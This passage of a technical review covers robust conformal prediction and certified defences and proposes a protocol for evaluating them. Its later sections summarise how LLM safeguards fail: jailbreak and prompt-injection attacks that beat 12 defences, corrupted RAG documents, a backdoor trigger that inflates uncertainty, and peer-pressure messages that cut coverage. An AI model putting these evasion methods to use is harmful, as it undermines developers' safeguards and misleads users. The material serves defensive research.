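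Cauchois and colleagues (2020) use a broader limit. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, the method takes an upper bound on an f-divergence between the calibration and test distributions and returns sets that keep their coverage for any shift within that bound. F-divergences measure how much two distributions differ. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over test inputs of the logarithm of the ratio between their test and calibration probabilities.

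The choice of measure has a large effect. The ten-class attack has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, but a limit of 2.3 also allows shifts in which 10% of test inputs are of a kind that almost never occurs in the calibration data. To keep 90% coverage under all the shifts within this limit, the user would have to calibrate at about 99.9999999996%, which in practice means returning every label.

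Cauchois and colleagues estimate the size of the shift from data, which is reasonable for gradual changes, such as a new camera or a different hospital. But an attacker has no reason to stay within past variation. An attacker who finds a single picture whose prediction set misses the true label can submit it repeatedly, which produces a very large shift under any of these measures.

One can also treat altered inputs as a distribution shift, but the resulting sets are larger than necessary. For example, smoothing with ε/σ = 0.5 shifts a Gaussian by half a standard deviation, which gives a KL divergence of 0.5²/2 = 0.125. If that is all the user knows, ordinary 90% sets could fall to about 72% coverage. RCP1's formula, which uses the fact that both distributions are Gaussian, guarantees 78% against the same attacker. Zargarbashi and colleagues note more generally that the divergence limit is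 a relaxation of the original problem, and cite comparisons by Gendler and colleagues in which RSCP's sets were as small or smaller.

### Testing against unforeseen attacks

Nobody can certify a defence against every kind of change, so some researchers measure how well a defence copes with attacks its designers didn't prepare for. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, began with a small set of attacks and later expanded it into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA.

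A summary by OpenAI explains the idea behind the first version. The evaluator attacks a model at many strengths with a type of distortion held out from training, then compares the result with that of a strong defence designed with knowledge of that distortion. The summary reports that training against ℓ∞ attacks at first also improved robustness to ℓ1 attacks, but further training reduced robustness to ℓ1 attacks while robustness to ℓ∞ attacks stayed about the same.

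ImageNet-UA has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. They work much like PGD, but the attacker optimises the settings of a visual effect instead of the pixels. In the "wood" attack, these settings control a pattern of concentric rings laid over the photograph. The attacker follows the gradient towards the most harmful pattern, within a limit on the settings.

The main score is a model's average accuracy under eight of the attacks: wood rings, snow, elastic warping, pixelation, coloured polygons (kaleidoscope), JPEG compression, Gabor noise (a textured pattern) and "glitch", which shifts colour channels in horizontal bars. The other 11 are available for tuning. Defenders may not train on the eight test attacks and must let the attacker compute gradients. A study checked that people could still recognise the pictures at the attack strength used for the main score.

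The next table shows accuracy for some of the models. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and the last three are more recent. The PGD attack has an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

| Model and training | Clean | PGD | Average of eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ attacks | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 attacks | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
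| ConvNeXt-V2-large, standard | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ attacks | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2, large-scale pretraining | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

(Another table in the paper gives DINOv2 27.7% under PGD and 27.2% on average. The eight separate results average 27.7%, so the figures above are more likely to be right.)

Robustness inside a norm ball is a poor predictor of scores on unforeseen attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely under PGD but does almost twice as well on the unforeseen attacks as the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues compared optimised attacks with unoptimised versions of the same effects and found that the unoptimised versions did only moderate damage, much like ordinary image corruption. Testing a model on random snow is therefore a poor way to measure its robustness to snow optimised by an attacker.

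The paper recommends training on ℓ2 attacks as a stronger baseline than training on ℓ∞ attacks, but this advice depends on one of the eight attacks tested, JPEG compression. Under that attack, the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 attacks has 39.7% accuracy and the one trained on ℓ∞ attacks has 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. A different choice of eight attacks could have reversed the recommendation.

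Averaging accuracy over attacks also overstates a defence's robustness if the attacker can choose which attack to use. DINOv2's average accuracy is 27.7%, but an attacker who always used snow would cut it to 14.2%, and one who picked the best attack for each image might cut it further.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) addresses this with separate leaderboards for average and worst-case performance. It uses nine types of attack, including three from the 2019 work, at 20 strengths each, and compares defences with an estimate of the best accuracy possible against each attack alone. On CIFAR-10, the top models differ between the two leaderboards. One of the top three for average performance scores 65.4 and was trained on ℓ2 attacks with a million extra synthetic images. Two of the top three for worst-case performance score only 3.3 and 3.0, and were trained on attacks limited by an estimate of how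 different two images look to people.

On a CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, combining ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which mixes training images with other patterns, raised average accuracy from 37.3% to 45.1%. But the models in these results are ordinary classifiers that have no certificates and don't return prediction sets. We therefore don't know how well a smoothed classifier or a robust conformal method would do, or whether training for a larger certified radius would improve or worsen performance outside the ball.

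### Do certificates create false confidence?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates could make systems less secure by giving people too much confidence in them. A word such as "guarantee" suggests complete protection to anyone who doesn't study the conditions. A company that believes its model is certified against adversarial examples may see no need for other security measures, which would leave nothing to stop an attacker who uses a rotation, a different norm or a larger change. Cullen and colleagues call this "security theater", and they are also concerned that attackers can use certificates as a guide.

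They add that a radius is hard to interpret. A ball of radius 2 might contain the whole dataset around one picture and no other genuine picture around another. A user who doesn't know which is the case can't tell whether a radius of 2 is reassuring. Since altered inputs can have certificates too, they conclude that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate.

A bounded guarantee still rules out a known class of attacks. Attackers must either make larger changes, which other controls or a person may catch, or find a different kind of attack. Even a Shadow Attack has to change the input by more than the radius certified for the original.

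Cullen and colleagues consider this reply and accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they argue that complacency is likely to outweigh the benefit, especially among people who know about the guarantee but not its limits. They support this claim about behaviour mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data that companies can turn into advertising. They don't measure whether people who deploy certified models neglect other defences. Their case for clearer communication is strong, but it doesn't show that an organisation that keeps its other defences would be safer without certificates.

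Users may be more likely to misunderstand a guarantee for prediction sets than one for classifiers. A certified radius at least shows that the guarantee has a limit, while "90% coverage" gives no sign of one and sounds like a statement about the particular image.

A partial guarantee still limits how far average coverage can fall. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage within its radius, and an attacker can exceed that radius on at most 2% of inputs. Even if the prediction sets for those inputs all miss the true label, overall coverage is at least 88%. An unprotected method has no such floor, since faint changes to all the inputs could cut its coverage much further. The floor applies only to the average, so people whose inputs are in the 2% may get a wrong set every time.

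## How do threat models change for graphs, text and language models?

An attacker can change a pixel value by one step out of 255, but graphs and sentences don't allow such small changes. A link between two web pages either exists or doesn't, and no word lies a hundredth of the way from "safe" to "unsafe". The smallest possible change is to add, remove or replace a whole element, such as a link or a word.

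Norm balls are popular for images partly because, as Cullen and colleagues note, distance corresponds roughly to what people and machines can perceive. Threat models for graphs and text count changes instead of measuring their size. In text, however, the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. These threat models therefore also have to specify which kinds of change they allow.

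### Separate limits for added and deleted bits

The smoothing method CAS also works on binary data. A bit might record whether a document contains a given word, or whether two nodes of a graph are linked. Zargarbashi and colleagues let the attacker turn at most rₐ zeros into ones and at most r_d ones into zeros.

Take the vector 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0, and allow one addition and one deletion.

| Altered vector | Added | Deleted | In the certified set? |
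| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 2 | No |

The attacker can add at most one of six bits and delete at most one of two, so the certified set contains 7 × 3 = 21 vectors, including the original. A single limit of two changes of either kind would allow 37, including the vector with no ones.

Graphs need separate limits because they are sparse, meaning nearly all their bits are zero. A graph with 3,000 nodes and 6,000 links has about 4.5 million pairs of nodes. Noise that flipped each bit with probability 1% would remove about 60 real links and add about 45,000 false ones, leaving the classifier little useful information.

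CAS therefore uses a noise scheme by Bojchevski and colleagues (2020) that flips zeros with probability p₀ and ones with probability p₁. With p₀ = 0.01% and p₁ = 60%, the noisy graph keeps about 2,400 real links and gains only about 450 false ones.

Smoothing protects best against changes that the noise often makes. Suppose the noise turns a 0 into a 1 with probability p₀ = 1% and a 1 into a 0 with probability p₁ = 80%, and the true label's nonconformity score averages 0.30 over the noisy copies. If the attacker deletes one bit, the share of noisy copies with a zero in that position rises from 80% to 99%. In the worst case, only copies with a zero there have positive scores, so the average rises by a factor of 0.99/0.80, to 0.37.

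If the attacker adds a bit instead, the share of copies with a one in that position rises from 1% to 20%. These copies might all have a score of 1, and the average could then reach 0.43. The same calculation for more changes gives these limits:

| Bits changed | Highest average score, deletions only | Highest average score, additions only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
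| 3 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

These limits use only the average score, as RSCP does. The limits in CAS are usually tighter. The calculation takes a few milliseconds, so most of the computing time goes to running the model on the noisy copies.

The limits on additions and deletions swap when the user calculates the bound at test time. If an attacker has added up to two bits and deleted up to one, the bound on the received vector has to allow for up to two deletions and one addition, because recovering the clean vector could require those changes.

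### Results on a citation graph

Zargarbashi and colleagues evaluated CAS on 2,480 test nodes from Cora-ML, a graph of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to predict each paper's topic. No robust conformal method for binary data existed, so they extended RSCP to use as a baseline.

CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every radius and target coverage. Its advantage grew with the radius and, according to the paper, doubled or even tripled at larger radii, especially on ImageNet and Cora-ML. In this comparison, neither method corrected for sampling error, so the results show which bound is tighter but not how large fully guaranteed sets would be.

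The main results include coverage under a PGD attack for CIFAR-10 but only set sizes for Cora-ML. Testing coverage on a graph requires a different attack, because PGD changes inputs in small steps and a bit can only flip between 0 and 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite work by Mujkanovic and colleagues (2022) on graph defences as evidence that new attacks easily overcome defences without proven guarantees.

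The distinction between evasion and poisoning is also less clear on graphs. The network in this experiment classifies a node partly from its neighbours, so a false link to a test node can change the scores of nearby calibration nodes. A guarantee against evasion depends on clean calibration scores, which the user can ensure by computing them before the attacker can access the graph.

### Synonyms and random deletion

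The simplest certificates for text assume that the attacker can only replace words with synonyms. In *SAFER* (2020), the attacker can replace at most R words of a sentence, each with a synonym from a fixed table. A certificate proves that the predicted class stays the same for every sentence the attacker could produce this way.

Checking each altered sentence separately soon becomes impractical. If a sentence has 20 words with four alternatives each, an attacker who may replace up to three words can produce 76,080 altered sentences, and the number grows exponentially with R. SAFER avoids this by smoothing over random synonym swaps, so it needs only the model's outputs on many randomly altered copies of the sentence. Its guarantee doesn't cover typing errors, added words or synonyms missing from the table.

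Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another, gives the attacker more freedom. In 2023, Huang and colleagues published RS-Del, a method that certifies robustness under this threat model. It deletes each element of the sequence at random with a fixed probability, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over many such copies.

Suppose the deletion probability is 90% and the attacker replaces r words. With probability 0.9^r, the random deletion removes all r positions, and the copy of the altered text is then identical to the matching copy of the original. The attacker can therefore change at most a fraction 1 − 0.9^r of the votes. The same limit holds if the attacker inserts or deletes r words instead.

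If a class wins 98% of the votes, six edits cannot reduce its share below 51%, so it still wins. Seven edits could reduce the share to 46%, so the certified edit distance is six. The drawback is that the classifier sees only about ten words of a 100-word text at a time.

The vote also requires many model calls. To show that the true share is at least 98%, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the user needs 342 copies if they all agree and more if some don't.

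This argument could also provide robust prediction sets for text. If a nonconformity score between 0 and 1 is averaged over random deletions, r edits can raise the average by at most M = 1 − 0.9^r, which is 0.10 for one edit and 0.27 for three. As with RSCP, the user would have to correct for sampling error.

### Erase-and-check for prompts

Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check in 2023 for filters that block harmful prompts before they reach a language model. The attacker tries to disguise a harmful prompt by adding up to d tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads. The method works as follows:

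1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Erase up to d tokens in every way that could undo the permitted additions, and run the filter on each result.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any version.

One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter recognises 95% of harmful prompts without additions, it rejects at least 95% of them when the additions are within the limit.

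The cost depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the numbers are:

| Permitted additions | Filter runs |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 166,751 |

The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, and each extra run of the filter adds a chance of rejecting a harmless one. If the filter wrongly flagged each version independently with probability 0.1%, the defence would reject about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 runs and about 84% with 1,811. The versions overlap heavily, so the true figures would probably be lower. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the harmful request, because erasing tokens can't recover the original wording.

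### Corrupted documents

Many systems retrieve documents and give them to the language model along with the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker can plant false documents, for example by editing a public web page. The threat model limits the number of documents the attacker can corrupt, but not what the attacker can write in them.

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, which it can do by vote for multiple-choice questions. Suppose eight of ten documents lead to answer A and two to answer B. Two corrupted documents can reduce A's lead to six votes against four, so A still wins, but a third corrupted document could produce a tie.

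The vote requires ten model calls instead of one. For free-text answers, the system can keep only keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, then use one more call to write a reply from them. The vote suits questions that a single document can answer. If the answer depends on combining two documents, the separate answers may all be wrong even without an attacker.

The next table compares the certificates using the examples above.

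| Certificate | Attacker's limit | What the certificate guarantees | Model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFER | R words replaced by listed synonyms | Same predicted class | One per random copy |
| RS-Del | Six edits of any kind | Same predicted class | At least 342 |
| Erase-and-check | A set number of added tokens | Rejection of any harmful prompt that the filter recognises without additions | 21 to 166,751 |
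| RobustRAG, vote | Two corrupted documents out of ten | Same answer | 10 |

### Filtering false claims

Conformal methods for language models mostly aim to limit false statements (hallucinations) that arise without an attacker. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, removes doubtful claims from an answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the method holds up when conditions change.

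A program splits each answer into claims, and a scoring model gives each claim a nonconformity score, here a measure of doubt. For each calibration answer, the user finds the lowest score among the false claims. With 99 calibration answers that each contain a false claim and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth smallest of these scores. The system keeps only claims with scores below the threshold.

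The guarantee is that, for at least 90% of questions, every remaining claim is true. It does not require any minimum number of claims to remain, and an empty answer counts as factual.

Chen and colleagues simulated misleading content by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones. A language model generated the false claims and kept only those it classified as ones it might have produced itself. Factuality fell sharply, to below the target.

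Calibrating with 10% false claims when the test answers had 25% left factuality far below the target. Using the same share in the calibration answers as in the test answers raised factuality back to the target, but left many more answers empty. An attacker who can choose the share therefore has an advantage over a defender who has to guess it.

This was a stress test rather than an adaptive attack, because nobody searched for false claims that the scoring model would rate as true. The reference documents were also correct. If an attacker had corrupted them, a false claim might have matched its reference, received a low score and passed the filter.

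### Abstention and adaptive thresholds

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) proposes a method that keeps learning during use and controls the error rate among the questions the model answers. "Bandit" means that the feedback is partial, and "adversarial" means that the feedback and the data need not follow a fixed distribution.

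The method builds on algorithms with bounded regret, which is the gap between their total result and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A lemma converts the regret bound into a bound on the error rate. The threat model is therefore broader than exchangeability allows, but the guarantee applies only to a series of questions as a whole. If the bound allows 50 errors in 1,000 answers, an attacker could try to concentrate all 50 on one topic.

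Recent work also tries to even out coverage between easy and hard prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts scores according to the prompt while keeping the usual guarantee on average coverage. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt. More even coverage would leave an attacker fewer poorly covered prompts to target, but both guarantees still assume exchangeability.

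### Attacks on answer sets

Six arXiv searches for work on conformal methods and attackers, four of them limited to 2025 and later, found only one study from 2025 or 2026 that directly tested answer sets under attack. The searches did not cover the wider web, and a shortage of published attacks is not evidence that the methods are safe.

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, used a backdoor to make language models' prediction sets larger. They fine-tuned four models so that a trigger in a multiple-choice question spread the probability more evenly over the options without changing the most likely answer. With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on every test question for three models and on 97.2% for the fourth. Any increase in uncertainty counted as success, so these rates don't show how much the sets grew.

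Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, ran a test that needs no access to training. They calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, then showed the models messages, supposedly from other models, that all gave the same wrong answer. With a shared threshold for the four models, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the messages all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

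The attacker changes the context around the question and leaves the question, the model's parameters and the calibration data untouched. A threat model based on edits to the question would not cover this attack.

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the result as a single system. Coverage dropped much more on questions where this system had little confidence but the set normally contained the correct answer.

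| Questions | Coverage without attack | Coverage under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| The tenth just above the confidence cut-off | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| The least confident tenth, as an attacker without the answers would rank them | 92.2% | 51.9% |

If the attacker targets only the questions in the last row, overall coverage falls only to 86.0%, so someone who monitors the average might not notice. Attacking a random tenth of questions lowers coverage on those questions by 14 points, compared with 40 points for the questions in the last row.

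Hu and Su stress that choosing these questions doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But the messages in the experiment always gave a wrong answer, which an attacker who doesn't know the correct ones can't ensure. An attacker who picked one of four options at random would name the correct one a quarter of the time, which would probably raise coverage on those questions.

The messages affected some models much more than others. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under attack was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. The messages followed a fixed pattern and were not optimised against each model, so Gemma's result doesn't show that it would withstand a stronger attack.

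One standard repair gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the test questions, but it has no effect here because the questions haven't changed. Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure brought average coverage back to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Like PERCP's list of known attacks, this recalibration works only if the defender anticipates the attack.

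### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Tests of other language-model defences show that a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads.

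For most of the 12 defences, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
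| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Up to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The attack success rate against one defence trained on known attacks rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Attacks on one defence that relies on a secret succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% when they did. The benchmarks differ between defences, so the table doesn't rank them.

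Nasr and colleagues define attackers by their access to the model and their computing power, which they assume is plentiful. They don't limit how many words an attacker may change. This suits language models, where an attack doesn't have to resemble innocent text, but a certificate for a few edits would cover only a small part of what these attackers can do.

Nasr and colleagues don't mention a certificate for any of the 12 defences they describe, although the original papers may contain theoretical claims. The attacks' high success rates are therefore evidence against the original tests, but they don't show that an attack can break a certificate such as erase-and-check within its stated limit.

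## How could an evaluation cover adaptive and unforeseen attacks?

The original tests of those language-model defences were misleading because the attacks weren't adapted to the defences. An evaluation of a robust conformal method can avoid this and other mistakes by following seven steps. Researchers already use most of these steps separately, but none of the evaluations of prediction sets discussed earlier follows all of them.

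### Name a budget for each stage

The evaluation starts with a written threat model. It sets separate budgets, any of which can be zero, for changes to training data, calibration data and test inputs. It also specifies what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. For RCP1, which uses one noisy copy of each input, the threat model might allow no changes to training or calibration data, an ℓ2 change of up to 0.25 to each test image, full knowledge of everything except the noise, and one attempt per image.

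Writing down the zeros shows readers gaps they could otherwise miss, such as the one in RSCP's guarantee that Li and colleagues exploited by poisoning the training data.

Scholten and Günnemann already set separate budgets for training and calibration data. A full evaluation would need a third, for test inputs.

### Put certified and attacked results side by side

For each attack strength, the evaluator reports the coverage guaranteed by the proof and the coverage measured on the same images before and under attack. If coverage under attack is further below the guarantee than chance can explain, there is a mistake. Coverage far above the guarantee suggests a loose bound or a weak attack.

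Researchers who verify neural networks also report how many cases remain undecided. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network classifies 83.5% of clean images correctly. A verifier certified 66.0% and ran out of time on 6.6%, which suggests that it found a successful attack on most of the remaining 11%.

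The evaluation should also include attacks beyond the certified radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) cites a 2019 warning by Carlini and others that testing at one fixed strength can make a model look robust when the attack has failed. An attacker allowed to change an image enough can turn a picture of a wolf into one of a husky, so coverage should fall almost to zero unless the prediction sets contain every label. If coverage levels off at 60%, the attack probably isn't working properly.

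### Attack coverage, set size and subgroups separately

An attacker may try to remove the true label from the prediction set or to enlarge the set. Each goal needs its own attack, such as Bao and colleagues' OPSA for set size. Qian and Xing report coverage and set size separately, but use the same one-step attack for both.

A third set of tests should check subgroups separately, since average coverage can hide failures within them. Hu and Su's attack on the tenth of questions where the model is least confident is a good example to follow.

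The evaluator should choose the subgroups before seeing any results. With 1,000 test images in ten equal classes, chance moves each class's measured coverage by about three percentage points. Even if every class had a true coverage of 90%, the lowest of the ten measurements would typically be about 85%.

### Adapt at least one attack to the defence

At least one attack should target the rule that decides whether a label enters the prediction set. If the method uses smoothing, that attack should average its gradients over the noise. Comparing it with a standard attack shows how much the adaptation matters.

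The 2019 paper by Carlini and others includes a checklist for such tests. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the checklist includes using adaptive attacks, using several different kinds of attack, and verifying that the attacks have converged. One way to check convergence is to double the number of steps. If coverage drops further, the first attack stopped too early.

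Lucas and colleagues propose another check for defences that use no randomness or whose noise is held fixed. Their "subspace grid-sweep" searches the space near an image by brute force for regions that the model misclassifies. If the sweep finds a failure that a gradient attack missed, that attack is too weak to support any claim of robustness.

### Combine the stages

An attacker with access to two stages can do more damage than separate tests of each stage suggest. Suppose RCP1 uses σ = 0.5 and protects against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.25, so it calibrates at 96.3% coverage to guarantee 90% under attack. The attacker relabels 1% of the calibration images so that their scores drop from above the threshold to the bottom of the list.

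Clean coverage falls by one point, from 96.3% to 95.3%, which still looks comfortable. But under the worst permitted attack on the test images, the guaranteed minimum falls by two points:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.953) − 0.25/0.5) = Φ(1.67 − 0.5) ≈ 88%.

Testing poisoned calibration data and altered test images separately would miss an attack that combines them. The proof for the combined version of CAS covers both the calibration and test stages. Bao and colleagues attacked both stages in their experiments, but in the same way, whereas an adversarial test would lower the calibration scores and raise the test scores.

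### Keep some attack types unseen

A second team chooses several types of attack and keeps them secret until the designers have fixed the model, the score, the threshold rule and every setting. The team then runs each attack once. This catches a defence that works only against the attacks its designers had in mind.

The second team can publish a cryptographic hash of its code at the start to prove that it didn't pick the attacks afterwards. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the code but doesn't reveal the code itself.

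Two existing tests come close to this. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid training on the eight test attacks in ImageNet-UA, but the attacks are public, so designers can still prepare for them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants had to choose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public.

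### Publish the code and the computing budget

A reader can't judge an attack without knowing how much effort went into it. The report should give the number of steps, starting points and noisy copies, the number of forward and backward passes per image, the running time in hours and the processor used, and the attacks that failed.

Cullen and colleagues ask researchers who develop certificates to report computing time, memory needs and how far the computation can run in parallel. They also want open code that outsiders can audit, and point to OpenDP, a differential privacy project whose developers check both code and proofs.

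Published code helps only if other people can run it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers on defences with public code but could run the code from only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions. A container, a file that packages the code with every library it needs, would prevent many of these failures.

### How much coverage varies by chance

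Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage, but an experiment with 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 test images measures 88%. Two sources of chance could explain the gap.

We can replace each calibration score with the probability that a new score is no higher. If there are no ties, the 1,000 scores become random numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the 901st smallest (0.9 × 1,001, rounded up), and its new value is the system's true coverage.

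The 901st smallest of 1,000 such numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters a = 901 and b = 1,000 − 901 + 1 = 100. Its mean is a/(a + b) = 901/1,001, or 90.01%, and its standard deviation is

√(ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1))) = √(901 × 100 / (1,001² × 1,002)) ≈ 0.95 percentage points.

The conformal guarantee applies only to mean coverage across calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail of the beta distribution shows how often a calibration set gives low coverage. Here, about 2% of calibration sets would give true coverage below 88%. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that the beta distribution is exact when there are no ties and a lower bound otherwise.

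**The test set.** Once the threshold is fixed, the number of test images whose sets contain the true label follows a binomial distribution. The standard deviation of the measured share is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 points.

The variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(0.95² + 0.95²), or about 1.3 points. A measurement of 88% is only one and a half standard deviations below the target. The next table gives the approximate probability of such results when the method works exactly as promised.

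| Measured coverage | Probability of a result this low or lower |
| --- | --- |
| 89% | 23% |
| 88% | 8% |
| 87% | 2% |
| 86% | 0.3% |

One run at 88% is weak evidence of a broken guarantee, because about one run in 13 would score that low or lower even if the guarantee held. A result of 86% would be strong evidence.

The combined distribution of empirical coverage is beta-binomial. Marques (2023) proves in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that this holds for any exchangeable data without ties, and that the distribution depends only on the error rate and the sizes of the calibration and test sets. A larger test set reduces only the variation from sampling test images. With 1,000 calibration images and unlimited test images, the standard deviation of coverage would still be 0.95 percentage points.

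Marques also calculates that a user needs 3,448 calibration examples for the true coverage to be within one percentage point of 90% with 95% probability, and 13,821 for it to be within half a point.

An evaluator can test whether an attack has any effect by comparing coverage on the same images before and after it. Suppose an attack removes the true label from 22 of 1,000 prediction sets and restores it to none. Coverage drops by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about √22/1,000, or 0.5 points. The attack clearly works, even though a final coverage of 88% wouldn't show that the guarantee had failed. For a smoothed method, both measurements should use the same noise, because new noise would also change some of the sets.

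### Repeated splits

Researchers often repeat an experiment with different random splits. For example, they might randomly split 2,000 labelled images into equal calibration and test sets 100 times. If the 100 runs were independent, averaging them would reduce the standard deviation from 1.3 points to 0.13.

The splits aren't independent because they reuse the same 2,000 images. Two calibration sets drawn this way share about 500 images. If the pool happens to contain many images that are easy to attack, attacked coverage will be too low in nearly every split.

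For R results with standard deviation s and correlation ρ between any two, the average has a standard deviation of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/R).

If the correlation between splits is 0.5, the standard error of the average over 100 splits is 1.34 × √0.505, or 0.95 points. More splits would hardly reduce it because the remaining error comes from the pool of images, so the evaluator needs new images.

By contrast, average clean coverage over many random splits approaches 901/1,001 even if the pool looks nothing like the images the system will receive in use, because shuffling makes the calibration and test images exchangeable whatever the pool contains. The clean results also vary across splits as if they were independent, because each depends only on how the shuffle ordered the ranks.

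Repeated splits are therefore useful for testing the code, but for little else. If ordinary conformal prediction averaged 88% coverage over 100 splits of clean images, that average would be about 15 standard deviations below the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends comparing the observed average with a simulated one, and treats a mismatch as a sign of an implementation problem.

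### A test plan for CIFAR-10

The following plan applies the protocol to RCP1 with σ = 0.5 and a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.25. It splits CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images into 5,000 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The evaluator develops the attacks on training images to avoid tuning them on the images used for evaluation.

The "guaranteed minimum" comes from RCP1's formula, Φ(1.78 − ε/σ), where 1.78 is Φ⁻¹ of the 96.3% calibration level. Every coverage test also reports set size and coverage for each of the ten classes.

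| Test | Attacker's change | Main measurement | Guaranteed minimum, or what to look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Code check | None; calibrate at 90% without protection | Coverage over 100 splits | Average should be very close to 90% |
| 2. Clean baseline | None; calibrate at 96.3% | Coverage and set size | Coverage should be about 96.3% |
| 3. Smoothed PGD | ℓ2 up to 0.25, lowering the true label's average probability | Coverage | 90% |
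| 4. Cut-off attack | ℓ2 up to 0.25, lowering the share of noisy copies that pass the threshold | Coverage | 90%; compare with test 3 |
| 5. Size attack | ℓ2 up to 0.25, with OPSA's objective averaged over noise | Set size | None for set size |
| 6. Ten attempts | Images from test 4, each submitted ten times | Share of images whose true label is in all ten sets | 35% |
| 7. Larger radius | Test 4 at ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1, then higher | Coverage | 78% at 0.5 and 41% at 1; coverage should approach zero |
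| 8. Other norm | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | Coverage and set size | About 4%, so almost none |
| 9. Poisoned calibration | 50 of the 5,000 labels changed | Coverage on clean images | About 95.3% |
| 10. Two stages | Tests 9 and 4 together | Coverage | About 88% |
| 11. Poisoned training | 2% of training images altered, as in Li and colleagues' attack | Set size for the targeted images, before and after test 5 | None for set size |
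| 12. Hidden types | Chosen by a second team, such as rotation or blur | Coverage and set size | None |

Tests 3 and 4 could reveal a mistake in the proof or the code. With this much data, the standard deviation of coverage under the worst permitted attack is about 0.7 points. This is slightly more than for ordinary conformal prediction, because any shortfall in clean coverage roughly doubles under attack. Coverage of 88% or lower would occur by chance in fewer than one run in 100, so it would be strong evidence of a mistake here, though the same result was weak evidence with 1,000 images of each kind.

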